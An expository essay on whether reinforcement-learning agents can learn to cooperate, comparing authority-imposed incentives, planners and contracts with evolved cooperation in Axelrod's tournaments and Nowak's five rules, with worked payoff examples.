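# Learnt cooperation among artificial agents, compared with imposed and evolved cooperation

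## The question, and the games and learning rules used to study it

Learnt cooperation is cooperation that agents arrive at by trial and error, each in pursuit of its own reward. Research on it goes back to a question the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984): under what conditions does cooperation emerge among egoists without a central authority? The most famous answer, given by Thomas Hobbes more than three hundred years earlier, was that selfish individuals cannot cooperate until a strong government polices them. Axelrod thought they could do so without one, provided they were likely to meet again. His favourite example was the United States Senate, whose members compete for attention at home but still trade favours because each gains when the favour is returned.

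The programs in Axelrod's computer tournaments kept the strategies they were written with. A learning agent builds its strategy from the rewards it receives, while the agents around it do the same. This splits Axelrod's question into whether cooperation, once two agents have it, rewards each of them enough to last, and whether agents that start out ignorant or defecting ever get there. Even if cooperation would last, agents might never learn it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, make the related criticism that older work mostly studied cooperation under natural selection or imitation, and that success there does not establish that individuals can learn to sustain cooperation from their own experience.

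Axelrod assumed that each player's payoffs already include any concern that player has for others, so a sister who cares about her brother still counts as self-interested. For an artificial agent, though, the payoff is a number that a designer writes into a program. An egoist in this setting is an agent that learns only from its own number, and a designer who adds other agents' welfare to that number has changed the problem.

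### The donation game

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if none cooperates than if all do. Axelrod's example is two industrial countries with trade barriers. Both would be richer if both removed their barriers, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does.

The simplest formal version is the donation game, in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector does neither. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's listed first.

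| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, the row player gets 3 − 1 = 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other player defects, the row player gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases because it saves the cost of cooperating. The other player can reason in the same way, so both defect and each get 0, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

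Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. In a single round it is the only equilibrium. The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, which Axelrod defined by two conditions. First, the payoffs must rank, from highest to lowest, as temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff (here 3, 2, 0 and −1). Second, mutual cooperation must yield a higher average payoff than taking turns exploiting each other (here 2 per round rather than 1).

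"Cooperation" in this sense is a neutral term. Two firms that keep their prices high at the customer's expense are cooperating with each other, and Axelrod noted that his theory could also be used to prevent such arrangements.

### Repetition and the discount factor

Two players can have a reason to cooperate if they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, a version called the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Repetition alone is not enough. If both players know that there will be ten rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth, because there is no later round to affect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same applies to every earlier round. This reasoning fails when the players do not know which round will be the last.

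When a game has no known end, a player has to compare streams of reward using the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. Axelrod, who wrote it as w, discounted later payoffs because players value them less and because there is always some chance that the players will not meet again. A reward of 1 in every round is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 10, so endless mutual cooperation in the running example, which gives 2 per round, is worth 20. Researchers choose γ for artificial agents and often set it high. Geng and colleagues ran all their simulations at 0.999, where a reward a hundred steps away still keeps about 90 per cent of its value.

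Suppose that both players use permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. A player who defects against this strategy gets 3 once and at most 0 in every later round, for a total of at most 3. A player who keeps cooperating gets 20. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so cooperation is an equilibrium. At γ = 0.2, cooperating yields 2.5 and defecting yields 3, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection.

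If both players always defect instead, a player who cooperates for one round loses 1 and does not change the other player's next move, so constant defection is also an equilibrium, at any value of γ. The same game with equally patient players has at least one equilibrium worth 20 to each player and another worth nothing. Geng and colleagues find both kinds of equilibrium even among agents that remember only the previous round. Permanent retaliation and win-stay, lose-shift (cooperate after both players made the same move, defect after they made different ones) can each sustain cooperation, and always defecting is also stable.

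Under the folk theorem, infinitely repeated games have many different equilibrium outcomes. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, extended this result by showing that equilibrium puts virtually no restriction on what an observer would see over any finite stretch of play. Axelrod proved that no strategy is best against every opponent when the future matters enough, because a player should always defect against a constant defector but never against a permanent retaliator.

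The way agents learn matters because equilibrium analysis identifies only which outcomes can last. Where a pair of agents starts and how they adjust their behaviour determine which of those outcomes they reach.

### Larger groups and simulated worlds

The public goods game extends the dilemma to k players. Each player may contribute an amount c to a pool, which is multiplied by a factor r, larger than 1 but smaller than k. All k players then share the pool equally, whether or not they contributed. With four players, c = 1 and r = 2, a player gets back only half of each unit they contribute, so each does better by contributing nothing. Yet each player nets 1 if all four contribute and 0 if none do.

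Both games reduce cooperation to a single choice. In a sequential social dilemma, agents move about a simulated world, and cooperating takes a course of behaviour, such as harvesting a shared resource slowly enough for it to recover. Because no single action shows whether an agent is cooperating, researchers have to measure cooperation by its results. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) points out that these measures can disagree. For example, the sum of all rewards may be high while the worst-off agent gets almost nothing.

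### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning in which actions that brought more reward become more likely. Most studies in this field use learning rules from two families.

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each situation s and action a. The entry is the agent's running estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that situation. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

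Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new evidence gets relative to the old estimate. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe the new value in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* as a combination of past experience, the present reward and guidance from the future.

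One update in the repeated donation game shows what the last term does. Suppose the situation is the previous round's pair of moves, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both players have just cooperated, and the agent's estimates for this situation are 10 for cooperating and 8 for defecting. This round the agent defects and the other player cooperates, so the agent receives 3, the highest payoff in the game. The agent is now in the situation where it has just exploited its partner, and suppose its highest estimate there is 4. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation then falls from 8 to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 4) = 7.86. If the agent had cooperated, it would have received only 2 but stayed in the situation where its highest estimate is 10, and the estimate for cooperating would have risen to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.9 × 10) = 10.1.

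An agent with such a table would usually take the action with the higher entry. It defected here because Q-learners also explore. With probability ε (the exploration rate), they choose an action at random. Without exploration, an agent could never correct a wrong estimate of an action it had stopped taking.

The other family, policy gradient, adjusts behaviour directly. The agent holds a probability for each action, plays for a while, and then shifts the probabilities a little in the direction that raises its expected reward. In the one-round donation game, if the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is 3q − p. Raising p always lowers this payoff, so every step lowers p, whatever the partner does. The benefit of 3 that the agent gives by cooperating appears only in the partner's payoff, so it doesn't affect the agent's step. Many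 current methods, known as actor–critic methods, combine the two families by using a table or network of value estimates to guide the changes to the probabilities.

### Why other learners make the world unstable

Q-learning has been proved to converge to the correct values for a single agent in a world with fixed rules and finitely many situations and actions, under certain conditions on the learning rate. The proof no longer applies when the world contains other learners, because each time one of them improves its strategy, every other agent faces a different environment, even though the game's rules stay the same. Du and colleagues call this non-stationarity and list it as a central difficulty of the field.

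The running example shows how it can mislead. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates in 80 per cent of rounds. Ignoring effects on later rounds, the agent then earns 1.4 on average by cooperating and 2.4 by defecting. Later the partner has learnt to cooperate in only 20 per cent of rounds, and the figures fall to −0.4 and 0.6. If the agent's estimate for cooperating comes from the early period and its estimate for defecting comes from the later one, it will rank cooperating higher, at 1.4 against 0.6, even though defecting earned 1 more in both periods. Cooperation between learners may therefore be a mistake that neither has yet corrected, and anyone who reports such cooperation has to rule this out.

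The simplest response is to ignore the problem, as a naive learner does by treating the other agents as a fixed part of its environment. Such learners often fail to settle into stable behaviour. A learning-aware agent accounts for how its own actions change what the others learn. The instability may also be useful. Du and colleagues cite an argument by Leibo and co-workers that a growing population can push agents out of habits they would otherwise keep.

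Researchers commonly train agents by self-play, in which each agent plays against copies of itself. This requires no separate partners and gives each agent an opponent of equal skill. A cooperative agent also tends to have an equally cooperative partner, which is not guaranteed when it plays with unfamiliar agents.

### What changes on each route to cooperation

Hobbes's authority changes the payoffs. Suppose it imposes a fine of 2 for each defection. In the running example, defecting against a cooperator now brings 1 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector brings −2 instead of 0. Cooperating is better in both cases, and a self-interested agent needs no memory or patience to choose it. Axelrod deliberately ruled this out by not letting his players change each other's payoffs or make enforceable threats.

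Selection changes which agents exist without changing the payoffs. In a large population split evenly between cooperators and defectors, with agents paired at random for one round, cooperators get an average payoff of 0.5 and defectors get 1.5. If agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, defectors take over, even though no individual changes its behaviour. Selection favours cooperators only if some further arrangement gives them the higher average payoff.

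Learning changes what one agent does during its own existence. Geng and colleagues note that learning and selection can both follow replicator equations, in which whatever does better than average grows. In selection, what grows is a strategy's share of the population, and in learning it is the probability that a single agent takes an action. Both processes also end in defection if nothing is added to the one-round game. Selection needs a population and generations, whereas a learner needs only its own rewards and enough time to try the alternatives.

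Imitation falls between them. An imitator changes during its own life, but it changes by copying a more successful neighbour, so it must see what others earn. Geng and colleagues group imitation with selection, because what changes is how widely each strategy has spread. Zheng and colleagues report behavioural evidence that imitation accounts for about 62 per cent of people's strategic choices, which leaves many for other kinds of learning to explain. A short version of Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* names trial-and-error learning, imitation and blind selection as separate ways for players to come to cooperate, so his theory is not tied to any one process.

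Human data is a possible fourth source of cooperation. A large language model learns first from human writing, which includes many accounts of promises, favours and grudges. If two such models cooperate in a donation game, they may be reproducing what people do or recommend without having learnt anything from the game's rewards.

Researchers disagree about which of these sources cooperation among artificial agents requires, and five views cover most of the ground.

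- Cooperation must be imposed, because agents that pursue their own reward will defect unless an authority changes what defection pays.
- Cooperation must be evolved, because only selection among many competing strategies produces agents that cooperate and can withstand those that do not.
- Reward learning is enough when the environment is right, because ordinary learners that value the future will find cooperation wherever present conduct affects later rewards.
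- Agents must take each other's learning into account, because naive learners drift into defection even where cooperation would pay them both.
- Cooperation is inherited from human data, because models trained on what people write pick up human habits of cooperation before they play a single round.

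## The view that cooperation must be imposed

Thomas Hobbes gave this view its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people without a common power over them are in a war of every man against every man, and that promises cannot end it. Whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other party will keep theirs later, so neither has much reason to begin. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to make the punishment for breaking a promise greater than the gain.

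The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) made a similar argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* about a pasture open to all. Each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin put little trust in appeals to responsibility. He gave the example of a bank robber, who treats the bank as a commons and whom nobody expects to stop by appealing to his conscience alone. Hardin recommended coercion that a majority of the people affected have agreed to, such as taxes.

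The argument is, if anything, stronger for learning agents, because a person might keep a promise out of shame, while a learning agent responds only to its reward. In the one-round donation game, every policy gradient step makes cooperation less likely, so an agent that learns faster, or from less noisy estimates, reaches defection sooner. On this view, better learning cannot solve the problem, so someone has to change the reward for defection.

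A fine can make agents learn to cooperate. If an authority charges t for each defection, an agent that cooperates with probability p against a partner that cooperates with probability q has an expected payoff of 3q − p − t(1 − p). Raising p changes this payoff by t − 1 times the increase. When t exceeds the cost of cooperating (c = 1), the learning rule that lowered p without the fine therefore raises it.

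Repetition weakens the argument, but constant defection remains an equilibrium in which learners can get stuck. A fine above c removes that equilibrium, because a player who stopped defecting would then gain in every round. The strongest argument for authority is therefore that it can remove this bad outcome, which repetition does not.

### An authority that makes mistakes

So far the authority has always known who defected. Suppose instead that it judges each player correctly with probability y, and that its errors go both ways: it lets a defector off with probability 1 − y, and it fines a cooperator with the same probability. A defector then expects to pay yt and a cooperator expects to pay (1 − y)t. Cooperating costs c and saves the difference between the two expected fines, so it is the better choice only if

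(2y − 1)t > c.

With t = 2 and c = 1, the authority has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, the expected payoffs are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1.4, 1.4 | −1.6, 1.6 |
| **Defect** | 1.6, −1.6 | −1.4, −1.4 |

Defecting is still better by 0.2 whatever the other player does, so both players defect. Each expects a payoff of −1.4, compared with 0 if there were no authority.

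In *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) set out a version of Hardin's pasture with two herders. They make 10 each if both limit their animals and nothing if neither does, while a lone defector makes 11 and a lone cooperator loses 1. A herder therefore gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, as in the donation game, so a fine of 2 needs the same 75 per cent accuracy. Ostrom uses a misinformed regulator of this kind to argue that outside control can fail to achieve its own aim, since its proponents tend to assume that the regulator knows what the herders are doing.

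An authority can make up for some inaccuracy by setting a larger fine. The condition above gives t > c/(2y − 1), so the fine has to exceed 2.5 at 70 per cent accuracy and 5 at 60 per cent, and at 50 per cent no fine is large enough. With a fine of 5 and 60 per cent accuracy, mistaken fines take an average of 2 per round from a cooperator, which is the whole gain from mutual cooperation. Below that accuracy, a fine large enough to produce cooperation leaves the players worse off than they were without fines, unless the authority returns the money to them.

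Learners face a further difficulty because they have to discover from experience that cooperating is better. At 80 per cent accuracy and a fine of 2, its advantage is only 0.2 per round, which is hard to detect when fines arrive partly at random.

### Communities that wrote their own rules

Ostrom's chapter quotes the political scientist William Ophuls, who thought the tragedy of the commons made the case for a government with major coercive powers "overwhelming". Others used the same model to argue for private ownership instead. Ostrom noted that both camps expected outsiders to impose the change. People who share a pasture or a fishery can often change their own rules, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who cannot alter the terms the district attorney offers them.

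Her example was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had come to the point of violence over the best spots by the early 1970s. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade trying different ways to share the spots. Under the rules they settled on, the fishers list every usable site each September and draw lots for a starting place. They move one site east each day until January and one site west each day until May, so everyone has the same chance at the migrating fish.

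Cheating is easy to detect under this scheme, because the fisher with the right to a good site will be there early in the morning and has every reason to object. In the fine calculation above, y is therefore close to 1 and monitoring costs almost nothing. Officials could not have designed the scheme as cheaply. Ostrom thought a central government would have needed full-time staff fishing in the area to map the sites.

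Alanya refutes the claim that authority has to come from outside, but it is much weaker evidence that a community can do without coercion. The fishers were willing to defend their places physically. They deposited the signed list with the mayor and the local police each year, and national law had given cooperatives jurisdiction over local arrangements. Ostrom also presented both successes and failures among her cases. By trial and error, the fishers found new rules under which they no longer gained by cheating, but they had not learnt to cooperate under the old rules. Later experiments let artificial agents punish one another in a similar way.

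### Planners that learn what to pay

For artificial agents, the authority can be another learner. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, added a planning agent to games between two reinforcement learners. The planner observes the players' actions and gives each player a bonus or a penalty. Its goal is to maximize the players' total reward, not counting these bonuses and penalties.

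If the planner could give unlimited rewards, it could easily solve the problem by giving each player a bonus equal to the other's reward. In the running example, each player would then get 4 if both cooperated, 2 if one did and 0 if neither did, so cooperating would always be better. Baumann instead capped the bonuses and penalized the planner for giving them.

Ordinary trial and error is a poor way to train such a planner, because its payments affect total reward only by changing what the players learn next. Baumann's planner is therefore learning-aware and looks one learning step ahead, while the players themselves are naive learners. For each player, it calculates how a change in the payments would alter the player's next policy gradient step, and how that step would alter total reward. It then changes the payments in the direction that raises total reward. In the donation game, for example,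 each additional act of cooperation adds b − c = 2 to the total, and a higher payment for cooperating makes the player's next step more cooperative, so the planner raises the payment.

Baumann's prisoner's dilemma is the running example with 1 added to every payoff. Each player began by cooperating with probability 0.25. After 4,000 episodes, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004 per cent without the planner and 98.7 per cent with it. The planner at first rewarded cooperation, which required few rewards while cooperation was rare. When cooperation became the norm, the planner switched to punishing defection, which by then hardly ever happened, and the amount of reward and punishment it gave per round fell towards zero.

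When Baumann switched the planner off and let the players continue for another 4,000 episodes, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48 per cent. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator, it stayed at 99.6 per cent. A temporary authority can thus move learners from one equilibrium to another, but once it is removed they will not stay at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. The players could adjust only their probability of cooperating and could not respond to earlier moves, so they could not replace the planner's penalties with retaliation of their own. The experiment therefore does not show whether players with memory would have kept cooperating.

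The planner's success also depended on unusually good information, because it had access to the players' internal parameters and the exact values of their expected rewards. When Baumann made it estimate those values from sampled play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped to 61.3 per cent, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. Baumann acknowledges that agents may have reasons to hide their inner workings and suggests inferring their parameters from their behaviour, but leaves that for later work.

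In a harder test, the Coin Game, two agents collect coloured coins on a small grid. Each coin is worth 1 to whoever takes it, but when an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. In five training runs of 250,000 episodes, cooperation rose somewhat above the level of agents that take every coin they can, with large differences between runs. In one run, an agent did much worse than it would have if both had done so.

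Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tested income tax, a less targeted intervention, in a larger simulated world. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, and they differ in how much they earn from building. A planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner has to balance equality against productivity rather than resolve a prisoner's dilemma, but the study does test whether an authority can govern agents that adapt to its rules.

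Agents that learn together make each other's environment unstable, so Zheng, Trott and colleagues staggered the training of the planner and the agents it taxed. The agents trained first without taxes and then under highly random ones, so they knew how to respond to most rates before the planner began to optimise. In the four-agent world, the planner's tax beat a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez by 8 per cent on a weighted average of the agents' welfare, and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent respectively.

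High-earning agents also learnt to avoid tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. The planner still performed better than the other tax schemes, but this behaviour shows why an authority over learners must keep revising its rules.

The Saez formula requires an estimate of how strongly people's incomes respond to tax rates. An ordinary statistical estimate of this sensitivity from the simulated incomes was about 0.87, but the formula produced the best results when Zheng, Trott and colleagues set it at about 3. Much of the gap came from trade. When the most skilled builder faced a higher rate and bought fewer materials, the poorer gatherers earned less too. A regulator could therefore have accurate records of every income and still set the wrong tax. The project's first paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), gave the planner all public information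 about the world, including each agent's position, income and resources, which is more than most governments have.

Better information would not settle what the planner should aim for. In these simulations, the Saez tax always beat a stylised version of the United States federal tax on the welfare average, but often did worse on equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that the ranking of tax schemes depends on the welfare function chosen, and on the agents having no responses outside the actions in the model. On the political side, Hardin wrote that the great challenge was to invent "corrective feedbacks" that keep custodians honest. Neither Baumann's planner nor the tax planner has such feedbacks, because the researchers set the planner's aim and the agents it governs cannot contest that aim.

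### Incentives written before the agents act

A designer can also impose cooperation in advance by changing the reward that the agents learn from. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) did this for two agents that harvest apples from a shared tree, whose apples grow back faster when more remain. They recorded 500 episodes of random behaviour, each with a sudden loss of apples halfway through. They ranked the episodes by how well the group withstood the loss, using a score that combined consumption, remaining apples, inequality and the time agents waited between meals.

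A reward function fitted to this ranking gives higher totals to the better episodes. New agents then trained on the sum of this shared reward and their own consumption. In tests with three kinds of disruption, these agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of episodes, and they ate more in total than agents trained on their own consumption alone. Their resilience scores did not differ significantly from those of agents trained with QMIX, an established method for training cooperative teams. In a larger world with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents trained on their own consumption alone.

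No authority has to watch these agents once they are trained, but the designer had to know a great deal beforehand. The scoring requires knowing the full state of the world and when the disruption begins. The best version also relied on six features that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues wrote by hand, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance to the nearest one. They chose that version from 27 configurations, partly to exclude agents that preserved the apples by hardly eating. Each agent's reward also includes a measure of how the group is doing, so the agents are no longer the egoists that Axelrod asked about.

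### Contracts that the agents sign

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses contracts between the agents instead of a planner. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. The contract transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, without changing the total. If everyone accepts, the agents can still choose any action, but the transfers happen automatically.

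In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a defector pays 1.5 to the other player. The same contract works in the running example:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If both defect, the two payments cancel. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and any transfer above c is enough, as with a fine. A self-interested agent would sign, because it then gets 2, whereas refusing leads back to the original game, where it gets 0.

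Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a single agent proposes the contract, everyone can observe the full state of the game, and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, then every equilibrium without empty threats yields the largest possible total reward. The other agents will reject any contract that leaves them worse off than refusing would, so the proposer can keep at most the rest of the total. It therefore has a selfish reason to make the total as large as possible.

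By the same reasoning, the other agents may gain nothing. In the running example, the proposer can add a signing fee of 2 to the contract. Both players then cooperate, but the proposer gets 4 and its partner gets 0, which is what the partner would get under mutual defection. Letting several agents propose contracts does not solve this, because the best total is then no longer guaranteed. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness cap the transfers, which may lower the total.

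Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents reached the best possible total at every group size, far above agents that trained separately or could only give each other gifts. Cleanup was a more demanding test, because apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river and nobody earns anything for clearing it. The contract pays agents for each piece of waste they remove. With four or eight agents, standard training often settled on poor contracts, probably because the proposer was judging offers before the others had learnt how to behave under them. The researchers therefore trained all agents under randomly drawn contracts first, then froze that behaviour and trained only the proposing and accepting. In nearly all the complex games, contracts with this method did at least as well as a single controller running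 all the agents.

Whether such cooperation counts as imposed depends on what an authority is supposed to do. Nobody outside the group sets an aim, and every agent can refuse a contract, whereas Hardin required only a majority to agree. But agreement alone does not set contracts apart from the older view, since Hobbes's sovereign also begins with a covenant among the people it will rule, and Hardin wanted coercion that people had agreed to. The researchers also decided what the contracts could cover. In Harvest, another apple-gathering game, the agents could negotiate only the size of a charge for eating apples where few others grow nearby, so the researchers had already identified the harmful act for them.

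These contracts still need an authority to enforce them. Christoffersen and colleagues note that their agents cannot break a contract, because the program changes their rewards. Ostrom proposed a similar game in which herders write their own binding contract, but she warned that an outside enforcer may promise to act and then fail to. Without an enforcer, the payment of 1.5 becomes a gift, and the defector gains by withholding it. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that the option to make gifts cannot change a game's equilibria.

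## The view that cooperation must be evolved

Natural selection produced the cooperation among cells in a body and ants in a colony, without any authority to penalize those that stop cooperating. On this view, cooperation among artificial agents must also come from something like selection, because learners that follow their own rewards will not learn to cooperate.

The argument is that learning depends on the learner's own reward, while selection depends on how many copies of a disposition survive, whoever carries them. Suppose two siblings play the donation game once, where helping takes c = 1 from the helper and gives b = 3 to the other player. A learner that tries both actions finds that it always gets 1 more by defecting, so it stops helping. But a sibling has a 50% chance of carrying the same rare gene. A gene for helping siblings therefore takes 1 from its carrier and gives 1.5 on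 average to another copy of itself, so it can spread.

### Why selection alone produces defectors

Selection still needs some arrangement of this kind, as a short derivation shows. Let x be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random for a single round. Everyone meets a cooperator with probability x, so a cooperator expects bx − c and a defector expects bx. The average payoff in the population is (b − c)x. Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its lead over that average:

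dx/dt = x[(bx − c) − (b − c)x] = −c·x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators die out. The benefit b cancels out because cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive it. With c = 1 and an even split at the start, cooperators make up 12 per cent of the population after two units of time and less than 1 per cent after five. Although selection always favours the strategy with the higher payoff, the average payoff falls from 1 to almost zero.

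### Axelrod's tournaments

Repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile, but it leaves open which strategy does best. To find out, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987) reports that the first tournament had 14 entries and a program that moved at random. Some entries were intricate, including one that built a statistical model of its opponent and calculated the best long-run reply. The highest average score went to the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament, with 62 entries from six countries. Rapoport resubmitted tit-for-tat, and it won again.

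No code survives from the first tournament, but the programs from the second do. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran them on modern computers, repeating the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repeats and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so with different random numbers Axelrod might have announced another winner. Borufsen's program mostly behaves like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks whether its opponent looks random or hostile, and if so it starts defecting.

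The programs entered in the second tournament suited tit-for-tat. They cooperated in 75 per cent of moves on average, and Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants knew the earlier result and wrote programs to resemble tit-for-tat or cooperate with it. When the researchers reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, tit-for-tat fell behind Borufsen's program, which came only tenth. One accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long series of retaliations.

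The tournaments alone are weak evidence about evolution, because people wrote the programs and no program became more or less common. In his 1984 book, Axelrod therefore added a simulation in which each strategy's share of the population depended on its score in the previous round. A few strategies that were never the first to defect came to dominate.

The running example shows why exploiters can lose in such a simulation after a good start. Suppose each pair plays another round with probability w = 0.9, which makes ten rounds on average, and that 60 per cent of the population always cooperate, 30 per cent always defect and 10 per cent play tit-for-tat. Their average totals are 11, 18.3 and 13.7 respectively, so defectors spread fastest, and the unconditional cooperators they exploit become rarer. Once the population is 10 per cent unconditional cooperators, 76 per cent defectors and 14 per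 cent tit-for-tat, defectors average 3.4 and tit-for-tat players average 4.0, so tit-for-tat gains on the defectors.

### How many reciprocators it takes

Reciprocators succeed only if there are enough of them to begin with. In a population of only tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors, x now denotes tit-for-tat's share. The total payoffs per match are as follows, with the row player's listed first.

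| | Other plays tit-for-tat | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | (b − c)/(1 − w), (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c, b |
| **Always defect** | b, −c | 0, 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 20 each in the running example. Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. It has the higher average payoff if

x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c > xb,

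which rearranges to

x > c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)).

For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the threshold share of tit-for-tat players is 0.1/1.8, or about 5.6 per cent. At 5 per cent, tit-for-tat players receive an average payoff of 0.05 and defectors receive 0.15, so tit-for-tat dies out. At 6 per cent, the averages are 0.26 and 0.18, so tit-for-tat spreads.

A lone reciprocator among defectors therefore scores worse than they do. Axelrod proposed in the 1984 book that reciprocators could arrive in a cluster and meet each other more often than they would by chance. If they play a share s of their matches among themselves, they average 20s − (1 − s), while the defectors around them, who mostly meet other defectors, average close to 0. The cluster does better once s passes 4.8 per cent, or roughly one match in twenty, however small the cluster is relative to the population.

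No starting share is large enough unless w, the probability that the players meet again, exceeds c/b, which here is one third. The biologist Martin Nowak made this condition one of five, each for a different arrangement that lets selection favour cooperation. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives them as follows.

| Arrangement | Selection can favour cooperation if | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
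|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: players help relatives | relatedness r > c/b | siblings (1/2) qualify, cousins (1/8) do not |
| Direct reciprocity: the same pair meets again | chance of another round w > c/b | above one third |
| Indirect reciprocity: players help those with a good reputation | chance of knowing a reputation q > c/b | above one third |
| Network reciprocity: players interact only with neighbours | b/c > average number of neighbours k | fewer than three neighbours |
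| Group selection: groups of cooperators grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | n smaller than 2m |

The rules are simple because they come from simple models. The model for group selection, for example, assumes that payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction and that groups rarely split. In all five cases, though, cooperators receive more of the benefits of cooperation than they would if everyone met at random for one round.

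### Strategies that nobody wrote

Axelrod's first simulation was limited to strategies that people had submitted. In his 1987 study, he used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on inheritance, to produce new ones. Each strategy was a string of 70 genes, each standing for cooperate or defect, so there were about 10²¹ possible strings. Three previous rounds can go 64 different ways, and 64 of the genes each set the reply to one of these histories. The other six supplied an imaginary history for the opening moves.

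Each run began with 20 random strings, which all played 151-move games against eight programs from the second tournament. Axelrod had chosen these eight because a strategy's scores against them predicted its score against the whole field. Strings with an average score got one mating, and those one standard deviation above average got two. The offspring combined genes from both parents, with an occasional mutation. After 50 generations, the typical string scored about as well as tit-for-tat and made the same choice as it 95 per cent of the time.

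In 11 of the 40 runs, the typical string did substantially better than that. These strategies defected on the first move, used the opponent's response to test whether it could be exploited, and settled into cooperation with most of those that could not. No entrant in the tournament had managed this. Axelrod doubted that they would do well elsewhere, since they had adapted to eight fixed opponents and would have lost the source of their high scores if the opponents they exploited could have died out.

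The other 29 runs show that selection does not always find the best strategy. Once a population had settled on reciprocity, a mutant that opened with a defection did much worse unless it already had the genes to use what it learned from doing so. Most populations got stuck at a good strategy and could not reach a better one. A learner that changes its behaviour in small steps can get stuck in the same way.

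Axelrod also ran ten simulations in which the 20 strings played each other, so the environment evolved with them. Cooperation first declined, because few of the random strings responded to what their opponents did, and the best reply to an unresponsive player is to defect. The trend reversed after ten or twenty generations. Some strings had begun to reciprocate cooperation, and they did well with each other while losing little to defectors. This fits the threshold calculation, although here mutation and mating had to produce the reciprocators first.

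Simple reciprocity does less well in more recent results. Knight and colleagues entered the old programs in a tournament of 272 strategies, and six of the top seven had been produced by evolutionary algorithms. The best of the 1980 entries, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth. The leading strategies cooperated closely with each other but appeared to exploit weaker opponents. When strategies are selected for tournament score, how much they cooperate depends on their opponents.

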